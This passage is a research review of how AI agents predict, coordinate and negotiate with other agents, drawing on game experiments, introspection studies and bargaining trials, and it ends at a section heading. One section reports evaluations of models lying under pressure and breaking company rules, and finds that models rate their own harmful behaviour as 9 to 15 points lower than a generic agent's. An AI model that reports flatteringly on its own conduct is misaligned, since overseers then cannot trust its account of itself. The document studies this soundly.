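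Xie and colleagues also ran a few matches between language models, which suggest that skill against a familiar program may help little against an unfamiliar opponent. A model they trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, earned 38.3 points per match as seeker against the program that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss, but lost 8.6 per match against GPT-5.4. As hider, it earned 33.4 points against the program and lost 17.5 against GPT-5.4.

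### Opponent models in rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The researchers had four models from Google and OpenAI play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, and compared the results with those of 411 people who had faced the same programs. Some programs follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move. Others use patterns in the other player's moves to predict the next one, then play the move that beats it.

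Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule programs, mainly because they found the pattern sooner, since people eventually reached similar win rates. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B won less often as the match went on. Neither the models nor people did much better than chance against the most complex fixed rule.

Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score best. Every program they selected includes a forecast of the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each of the three moves. The programs for the two Gemini models keep a separate set of these counts for each move the opponent could have played last, for a total of nine numbers, and the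 program for GPT-5.1 keeps 27.

The extra numbers can greatly improve prediction. Suppose an opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock nine times out of ten. It plays each move a third of the time overall, so a simple count of its moves doesn't help predict the next one. A player that separately counts what the opponent plays after rock, after paper and after scissors will soon win about nine rounds in ten.

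Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses about the models, because a program can predict a model's moves without working as the model does. They also didn't ask the models for forecasts, so their results do not contradict the poor forecasts in hide-and-seek. The two experiments agree about opponents that model the player in return. All the fitted programs treat the opponent as not doing this, and win rates were mostly lower against the programs that do. Recent models seem good at finding regularities in an opponent that follows a fixed rule, but much weaker against one that learns from their moves.

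Agents' ability to predict an unfamiliar counterpart is fairly new. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents that used Chinchilla language models to forecast the opponent's next move and then played the move that beats it. Forecasts improved as model size increased from 400 million to 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

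Their work also contains some evidence about prediction across developers. The programs they found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models nearly as well, once the researchers had refitted the programs' numerical settings. The program for GPT OSS 120B did not, although OpenAI built both that model and GPT-5.1. So in this game, an agent could use one form of program to predict strong models from two companies, but it would still need data on each model to fit the settings.

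### Whether a model can predict a copy by consulting itself

If an agent could predict a counterpart running on the same model by asking what it would do in the counterpart's place, it would need no data on that counterpart. This would work especially well if models had privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning they could predict it better than an outsider with the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) treats comparing a model's predictions about itself with such an outsider's as the proper test of whether the model can introspect.

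*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour can. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own reply to a prompt, such as what the second character would be, without writing the reply first. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

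In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although the extra training included no questions about its own behaviour. They suggest that a model may compute its reply internally and then report the property it was asked to predict.

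The effect was limited. Without the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even with it, they failed on longer replies, such as when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it (74.5% against 76.5%). Training in self-prediction also did not clearly improve models' coordination with copies of themselves.

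*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation. Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data and design, so each may predict the other poorly simply because they are different. Separating the effect of similarity from that of a model's privileged access to itself requires comparing nearly identical models. The study used 21 open models, some of which differ only in the random numbers that started their training. The researchers asked each model which of two sentences is better English, or which of two words better continues a text. They also measured the probabilities that every model assigns to those sentences and words. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

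Each model's answers fitted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers allowed for similarity, no model's answers fitted its own probabilities better than those of other models. The researchers note that this is a null result and that larger closed models might behave differently. The models they tested were not trained to predict themselves, and judging grammar differs from predicting a reply, so the result weakens the earlier interpretation but does not refute it.

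Later work has not settled the dispute. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021) on tasks such as naming a particular word in an upcoming reply. But they did not compare each model with closely similar models, so similarity could also explain the advantage. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether a model can say in advance which considerations its forecast of an event will depend on. Models were only about one percentage point better at this for their own forecasts than for another model's.

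Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested introspection without comparing one model with another. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a Claude model's computation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Similarity to another model cannot produce that result, but noticing a planted concept is very different from predicting what one would accept in a negotiation.

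The dispute matters less than it may seem for an agent that faces a copy of itself, because nothing is more similar to a model than its copy. If self-consultation relies only on similarity, it should also work for predicting close relatives of the model. The agent needs to know whether its description of its own conduct is accurate enough to act on.

### What self-descriptions predict

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on behaviour closer to what an agent would want to predict, including lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine evaluations and nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed a given behaviour under various conditions and asked the model to predict its own rates. They then calculated the correlation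 r between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| What the model received | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

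Each column shows how well those answers predicted the model's own behaviour. With the exact test questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so asking about "you" gave no detectable benefit. The average of what other models said about themselves did at least as well. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers scored 0.27 against the model's own behaviour and 0.25 against that of the others.

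Similarity between the models does not explain this, because on the tests of whether agents break a company's policy, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably more accurate than smaller models at describing themselves. Models given a record of their own past behaviour still had no advantage over an outside analyst. When Blandfort and Pawar gave the same record to Claude Sonnet 4, its predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

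The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 9 to 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. An agent that used its view of itself to judge a copy would therefore tend to trust the copy too much.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, because the two teams asked models for different things. A model may compute the second character of a reply in the same step in which it answers a question about that character. But as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single step computes how often the model lies across many situations. Training can teach a model such rates, but they found that the training also changed the model's behaviour, so its answers partly described how it used to behave.

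A copy in a real deal also has its own prompt, so the agent would have to predict how a different prompt changes the copy's behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests models on such questions and finds some skill but much room for error. In one example, a small edit to a school-level arithmetic problem changed the models' answer from 623 to 622. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the edit would make no difference.

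### Running the counterpart's model

Binder and colleagues remark that anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a situation can run the model on that situation, so an agent does not have to ask it. An agent can do this even when its counterpart uses a different model, because most developers sell access to their models. A buyer's agent built on Claude could send a GPT model the seller's side of the conversation, if it knew which GPT model the seller used.

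The agent would still have to guess the seller's instructions, and a rough guess may not be good enough. In a similar test, Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from each evaluation's description, then ran the tested model on them. Behaviour in these scenarios correlated with behaviour in the real ones at only 0.14 on average, although the correlation reached 0.56 on one evaluation.

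Their best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models under the same conditions, which correlated with the tested model's behaviour at 0.53. Shapira and colleagues' table uses the same kind of information, and it also did better than asking a model. But an average of other models can only predict behaviour that models have in common. On the policy evaluation with the most variation between models, the average's correlation with a given model's behaviour was −0.09, so an agent would have needed a record of the counterpart's own behaviour.

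## Whether agents from different developers can coordinate without prior agreement

Two agents that meet for the first time have no record of each other's behaviour. If they want the same outcome, they may still coordinate, as long as each independently chooses a policy that fits the other's. Two papers from November 2026, by Oxford teams that share two members, reach nearly opposite conclusions about how often this happens. Hayler and colleagues found that agents built on frontier models fail to coordinate even in tiny games. Chirra and colleagues found that agents built on newer models coordinate better than any earlier method on two hard benchmarks, even when the partners come from different developers.

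### A game with a safe option

Hayler and colleagues' main example is the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game at once, which earns them 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong. He can also decline to guess, which earns them half a point.

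If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain. The light could earn them all 10, but only if they read it the same way. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, and the rules favour neither. Suppose Alice uses the light and Bob guesses, and let p be the probability that he follows the same convention as she does. On average the pair earns

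10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. If the two conventions are equally likely, the light earns 0 on average, less than ending the game at once. Bob faces a similar choice with a lower threshold. He should guess only if he is at least 52.5% sure that he is reading the light correctly.

Removing the wall therefore gets Alice only half of the possible gain, but she doesn't have to predict Bob. Hayler and colleagues treat this as the best policy for strangers. In their prompts, they told each agent that it would play with independently built partners and should aim for a high score with them.

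Most models used the light anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted no inherent reason to prefer either convention. It then chose "on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light for a warning and decided that "on means dog" was the natural reading. It didn't consider declining to guess. Each model had noticed a different thing that could make one convention stand out.

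### Programs that fit only themselves

Hayler and colleagues also had five models from five developers write complete programs for both roles in a single attempt, without testing them. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives average scores in five of the games.

| Game | A program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
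|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten-round version of Cat and Dog | 96 | 76 | 25 |
| Card game with one best convention | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Card game with two equally good conventions | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11 | −24 | −22 |

In Cat and Dog, some programs paired "cat" with "on" because they treated each as the first of its pair. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Both rules order the options but lead to opposite conventions. A program that uses alphabetical order would also reverse its convention if its developer translated the rules into German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

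The ten-round version should be easier, because the pair can learn from a mistake. If Bob misreads the light in round one, he can reverse his reading while Alice keeps hers, and they can still finish with 9 × 10 − 10 = 80 points. Using the safe option in every round would earn only 50. Programs written by different models averaged 25, which suggests that some never corrected a mismatch. For a correction to work, only one player can switch, because if both reverse their conventions after a mistake, the next round fails too.

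Surprisingly, programs by different models scored lower in the card game with a single best convention than in the one with two equally good conventions. In both games, the first player can reveal whether it holds card 1 or card 2 by playing A or C. When the two conventions were equally good, nearly every program matched A with 1 and C with 2, so strangers did almost as well as a program playing itself. In the other game, only the reverse matching earns the full 10 points, and some programs found it while others kept to the familiar order. A focal point helps strangers coordinate unless it competes with a better option, as with the higher-paying lever and the red arrow.

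In the narrow tunnel game, two agents have to swap places through a gap that only one can use at a time, and they lose a point each turn. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a video of two Waymo cars that kept yielding to each other. One agent must wait while the other goes, and a principle that both apply identically doesn't determine which one should wait.

The models did much better at a game where meaning suggests the answer. One player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which card in its partner's hand is the target. When they chose each move themselves, models from four developers did about as well with each other as people do, and they used the same kinds of hint. The programs the models wrote for this game did poorly because they relied on sorting the cards or counting positions.

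### More reasoning sometimes helps

Longer reasoning had mixed effects in Cat and Dog, although it should have reduced these failures if they came from too little thought about the partner. When paired with a copy of itself, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini earned an average of 3.2 points at low reasoning effort and 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the model more likely to invent a convention and assume that its partner would use it.

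Some newer models improved with effort. Playing Alice, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, although the older GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Larger models did not always do better. Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gives Bob no information.

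A model may therefore reason well about mathematics or code and still fail to consider whether its partner shares its convention. Models also often acknowledge in their written reasoning that the conventions are arbitrary, then settle on one to avoid losing the 5 points.

### Principles that developers could share

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents the same short text, called a coordination-friendly definition. It doesn't include conventions for particular games. Under the version they wrote by hand, an agent should reject any policy that uses a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or that assigns roles the players could just as well swap.

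The researchers paired GPT-5.2, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in every combination, for five games of Cat and Dog each. Without the text, the twelve pairings of different models averaged 2.9 points. With it, every pair earned 5 points in every game. Giving the models examples of good play from three other games instead raised the average to 4.8, but one pairing still lost an average of one point per game.

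The text lowers scores where a convention would have worked. In the ten-round game, GPT-5.2's score when playing with itself fell from 83 points to 50, because it used the safe option every time instead of building a convention. In the card game where nearly all programs already shared a convention, scores between different models fell from 9.5 to 7.1. An agent following the text rejects a convention if another would work equally well, even when its partners agree on one. An agent that knew p was above 0.75 would do better to ignore the text.

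It can also leave both players waiting. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the text, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate when playing with itself rose from 14% to 30%, because each copy waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to relying on brittle conventions. Their view is reasonable when a mismatch is as bad as it is in Cat and Dog, but less convincing in the ten-round game, where a pair can recover from an early mistake.

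They also searched for a better text automatically. A language model proposed versions, and the search kept those that helped programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast work together in two games. The resulting text tells agents to prefer actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations the partner might have. It also modestly improved play between other developers' models.

A text of shared principles in agents' prompts is itself a prior agreement, though a far more general one than a rule for a particular game. Developers would have to adopt the same principles, and their agents could not check each other's prompts to confirm that they had. Being unable to check matters less in pure coordination than in bargaining, because in pure coordination neither side gains by pretending to follow the principles.

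### Coding agents that test their policies

Chirra and colleagues gave models more time and better tools. Each coding agent ran in its developer's own programming software, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and had up to two hours to write a program to play a game. The agent could try out its program only by having it play with copies of itself. The researchers told the agents that the final score would come from play with independently written partners and warned them against private conventions. Agents in separate runs started from differently worded prompts and could not see each other's work. The finished programs played the test games without further help from the language model.

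One benchmark was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. The recipe changes, and sometimes only one cook knows it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The six standard kitchens pose three problems, with two kitchens for each. The cooks can infer the recipe from what a partner puts in the pot, press a button that reveals it for 5 points, or work out a signal during play and correct it using the results of deliveries.

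The table compares two coding agents with the best earlier method in each kitchen. All the scores come from pairing programs produced by separate runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer from partner's cooking, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Infer from partner's cooking, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Reveal button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
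| Reveal button, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Agree on a signal during play, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Agree on a signal during play, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The gap is widest in the last two kitchens, where a fixed convention isn't enough. Policies trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 and 194 points there when paired with themselves, but −81 and −30 when paired with policies from other training runs.

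The second benchmark was Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players can learn from how a partner moves the cards. In the standard version, with nine cards and perfect memory, Astra averaged 7.3 points across separate runs and Fable averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play, the best earlier method. When players had to remember the cards, Astra scored 6.5 and Fable 6.9, while earlier methods scored at most 0.3. A small sample of people averaged 5.7 in that version. With sixteen cards, both coding agents scored 8.0 and the earlier method scored 0.

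The more relevant test for agents from different companies paired programs written by OpenAI's models with programs written by Anthropic's. In every Overcooked V2 kitchen and Yokai version tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did when its own runs were paired with each other. Astra with Fable was the strongest pairing of different models. Some other pairings scored clearly lower than their programs did when paired with themselves, so the choice of partner still mattered.

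The programs succeed partly by modelling the partner. Chirra and colleagues found code that predicts what the other player will do, signals an intended convention, detects when the partner departs from it and changes course. While working on its program, Fable also wrote other possible partners and tested its program against them. These results therefore don't show that skill can replace prediction. The programs learn about the partner during the game instead of depending on a prediction made in advance.

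### Why the two papers disagree

The results may conflict because Chirra and colleagues used newer models, let them revise their programs and chose other games. They tested the first two differences by also having models write a program in a single attempt, as Hayler and colleagues had. The scores in the table are averages over the six standard kitchens, again for separate runs of the same model.

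| Model | Single attempt | After testing and revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −40 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 152 | 170 |

Revising Sol's program adds 63 points, and replacing Sol with Astra adds 56 without any revision. Either change closes most of the gap between Sol's single attempt and Astra's finished program. In a single attempt, Astra already beat the strongest earlier methods in nine of ten test settings, which also included Yokai and Hanabi. Revision helps weaker models more, but it can't fully make up for their weakness. Even after revision, Luna scored 8 and 4 points in the two kitchens where partners have to agree on a signal during play.

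The programming software adds little by itself. The first program an agent submitted, before it received any test results, beat the single attempt in only eight of 30 comparisons, while the finished program beat it in 25. The gain seems to come mainly from watching the program play and correcting it, although the agent never saw the program play with a stranger.

The game also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in both papers, scored well in Overcooked V2 after revision, but as Alice in Cat and Dog it nearly always used the light. The set-ups differed in another way too, since Sol wrote and tested a program for Overcooked V2 but chose a single move in Cat and Dog. Still, a newer model alone was not enough to solve Cat and Dog. Neither team tried Astra or Fable on that game.

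Overcooked V2 is more forgiving than Cat and Dog in two ways. A cook can watch its partner for many moves and adapt, whereas Bob sees one light and guesses once. The safe choice is also more attractive in the kitchens with a reveal button, which are the closest match to Cat and Dog because pressing the button deducts 5 points, as removing the wall does. For a single dish, if a cook has probability q of correctly guessing the recipe from its partner's signal, guessing earns 40q − 20 points on average and pressing the button earns 15. Guessing is therefore better only if q is above 0.875, compared with 0.75 in Cat and Dog.

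Models might also have learned good solutions to these kitchens from their training data, which would amount to a hidden prior agreement. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking the models about the benchmark. Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or describe the problems they pose, yet its programs beat every earlier method. The Claude models named all six, but none of the models tested could draw a kitchen exactly. In two new kitchens the researchers designed, Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points across separate runs, and Fable's averaged 64 and 75. Ordinary self-play training averaged 31 and 36.

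Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results. The models may still interpret actions in similar ways because they learned from much the same human writing. That would help them coordinate with each other and perhaps with people, but it might not help with a partner whose developer trained it to behave unusually.

The tests also gave each agent complete rules and a simulator to practise in. When agents from two companies have to divide up a job, they usually have neither. Their situation may be closer to Hayler and colleagues' games, in which the models had to choose without practice.

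### Partners that already have conventions

Hanabi, in which players cannot see their own cards, is a harder test because experienced players have conventions for what a hint means. Chirra and colleagues paired their programs with two kinds of outside partner: bots trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which a community of players built to follow a published set of conventions. The table gives average scores out of 25 in two-player games.

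| Player | With separate runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training that rewards randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's program | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

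The first method plays nearly perfectly with other runs of itself but is almost useless with the Will-Hanabi bot. Off-belief learning, which trains an agent to read a partner's past moves as if they had been random, does well with the human-trained bots but hardly better than the first method with Will-Hanabi. Success between separate runs of one method can therefore be a very poor predictor of success with someone else's agent. This is a reason to give the OpenAI–Anthropic pairings more weight than the scores in the Overcooked V2 table.

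Without instructions, Fable's programs lost less with unfamiliar partners. With a written description of the conventions, they scored almost as well with the Will-Hanabi bot as the bot does with itself (21.05). The description slightly lowered their scores with the human-trained bots, so knowing a convention helps only with partners that follow it. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as Fable's program. The network did well with all three kinds of partner.

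Language models also play Hanabi by choosing each move themselves. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models this way in teams of two to five. Mixed teams reliably scored between what the weaker and the stronger model scored with copies of themselves. Playing with a different model therefore lowered a team's score little beyond the effect of any difference in skill, whereas the early self-play agents did very badly with partners from other training runs.

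This is good evidence that general skill can let different models cooperate, with two qualifications. An unfamiliar partner could not lower the models' scores much, because even the best averaged only about 15 to 18 points, below most experienced human players. All the models also received the same kind of prompt, which in one condition included advice on Hanabi strategy. Hayler and colleagues found that mismatched conventions caused most failures in a smaller version of the game. In a typical failure, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was safe to play, but the player giving it had not meant that.

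### When the partner is a copy

A copy of the same model is a good partner in Cat and Dog if the model always chooses the same convention, because p is then close to 1 and the light is worth using. Gemini 3 Pro's separately written programs earned the full 10 points with each other but averaged −1.6 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs did worse with each other, averaging −7.5, than with other models' programs, where they averaged 1.2, though the −7.5 comes from only three pairings.

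Hayler and colleagues then told models that choose each move directly that they were playing with an identical instance of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It turned on the light almost regardless of the animal, so Bob learned nothing and a guess would earn 0 points on average. The small Qwen model also became less cautious, removing the wall in about half of the cases where it saw a dog, down from over 95%. The models acted as if they shared a stable convention with their copies, but they had no such convention. This fits the evidence that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour.

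*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of games. The researchers truthfully told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and had them play once without communicating. A score of 0 means the players did as well as in a standard equilibrium without coordination, 1 means the best possible joint result and −1 the worst. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Smaller open models often did well when the players had to make the same choice but badly when they had to make different ones, and several scored below −0.5 in games that required different choices.

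Copies of an agent struggle to choose differently from each other. If two copies independently choose the first of two options with probability a, they differ with probability 2a(1 − a), which is at most one half. A strong preference for either option lowers that probability, and copies that always choose the first option always match. To differ more than half the time, they need something that distinguishes them, such as being called player 1 and player 2. Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, so its copies must have had some such difference to use. Two unrelated agents with different habits might differ by accident, without any reasoning.

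Sinishaw and colleagues always told the models that they faced a copy, so their results don't show how much of the success came from being told this. Long and Teplica (2025) varied what the models were told in *The AI in the Mirror*. Players received 10 points in each of 20 rounds and could put any of them into a common pot. In the two-player version, each point put in lowered the giver's score by 0.2 points and raised the other player's by 0.8. The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and told each model either that it was playing with another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing with itself.

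The false label changed contributions by up to about 4 points a round. Apart from Llama, models generally gave less to a supposed copy when told to pursue the common good and more when told to pursue their own payoff. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models each round whom they were facing. The differences shrank to at most 1.3 points, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 mostly gave less to a supposed copy whatever their instructions.

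A third experiment used groups of four real copies. This time, Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when it knew the others were copies. These are older models, and many of the individual differences could be chance. Still, an agent that learns its counterpart runs on the same model can't assume that knowing this will make either of them more cooperative.

### What stands out to different models

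Aharon and colleagues studied focal points by testing more than 20 models on questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as which of five times of the week to choose. They measured agreement by multiplying the number of options by the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. Random choice scores 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

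On the Nottingham questions, people who were trying to match scored 2.18. Meta's Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves and Alibaba's Qwen models 2.14. People did clearly better than Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open models considered together. Models from one family agree more because their answers vary less, and some of that advantage disappears when a group includes models from different developers.

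Some of the models' attempts to predict their partner made coordination worse. They often chose the first option in the list, explaining that another language model would probably do the same. But the researchers had shuffled the lists, so the first option for one model might not be first for another. Longer reasoning didn't stop this. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option.

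A hint about what to look for helped more than extra reasoning did. Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham and should choose with that in mind. The mixed group then agreed more often than people did. When asked about times of the week, the models with the hint nearly always chose Saturday night, which was also the most common human answer.

The same hint failed when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida. When the researchers advised the models to pick the option most unlike the others, the models agreed much more often and tended to choose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. An agent given that advice would match others given the same advice, but it would usually fail to match a partner that chose Florida or the first option on its list.

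## Whether negotiation gains come from reading the counterpart or from general skill

When two agents bargain over a price, one often gets the better deal. It may have worked out what its counterpart would accept, or it may have opened with a bolder price, waited longer, calculated correctly or followed a habit that happens to suit its role. Final prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and many bargaining experiments report little else.

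### Stronger models get better prices

Early research found that the choice of model affects the price. *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025) had GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models haggle over 100 real products, from electronics to houses, and the more capable agents did better. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally capable. In one case, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to $900. The agent could have avoided this by following its instructions, without predicting the seller any better.

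Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the advantage with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded in a Slack channel without human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times, but people exchanged goods after only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Every agent in that run used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

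When Anthropic compared prices for the same item across runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. People did not notice these differences, rating the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides.

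All the agents were Claude models, so the results measure a strong model's advantage over a weaker one from the same company, not over another company's agent. Opus could also have gained partly by finding more eager trading partners, because the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic did not measure what the agents expected of each other. In one example, the opening price seems to have made much of the difference. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

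An agent can also lose value by misreading the person it represents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat with each one. The agents' rankings of the books matched the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

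### Telling an agent what the other side wants

An experimenter can test whether knowledge of the counterpart helps by giving it to only one of two otherwise identical agents. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a car purchase that covers ten terms, including price, delivery time, model, warranty and trade-in value. Each side has its own private weights for these terms, so both can often gain by trading one term for another. Suppose a service package is worth $2,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $500. A seller that knows this can offer the package for an extra $1,500, which gains the seller $1,000 and the buyer $500. A seller that includes it for free to please the buyer loses $500.

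The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. In the prompt, they also told agents with the list how to use it, for example by demanding something in return for whatever the other side needed most. Both agents always ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In the table, 0 means a result no better than walking away and 1 means the agent's ideal contract.

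| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. Given the standard errors, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of the gain that the list should have made possible. The buyer gained almost nothing from its own list. Information still slightly increased the joint score and brought contracts closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing.

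These scores cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If a failed negotiation counts as 0 for each side, the buyer's average hardly changes when the seller has the list (from 0.57 to 0.56), and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. However, the failure rate is unreliable. When Cosentino and colleagues reran the condition without lists in a later experiment, 5% of negotiations failed instead of 13%.

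When the experiment was repeated with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, failures did not increase this time, but informing the seller again helped the buyer (up 0.070) and not the seller (down 0.016).

The informed agents had noticed the list of their counterpart's preferences. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract, from each agent's private reasoning, what it believed the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and the right direction, such as a lower price. By the middle of a negotiation, informed agents were right roughly 70% of the time or more. Because the answers were in their prompts, this is stronger evidence that they paid attention than that they could infer preferences, although agents without the list also did better than chance.

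### Concessions that bring nothing back

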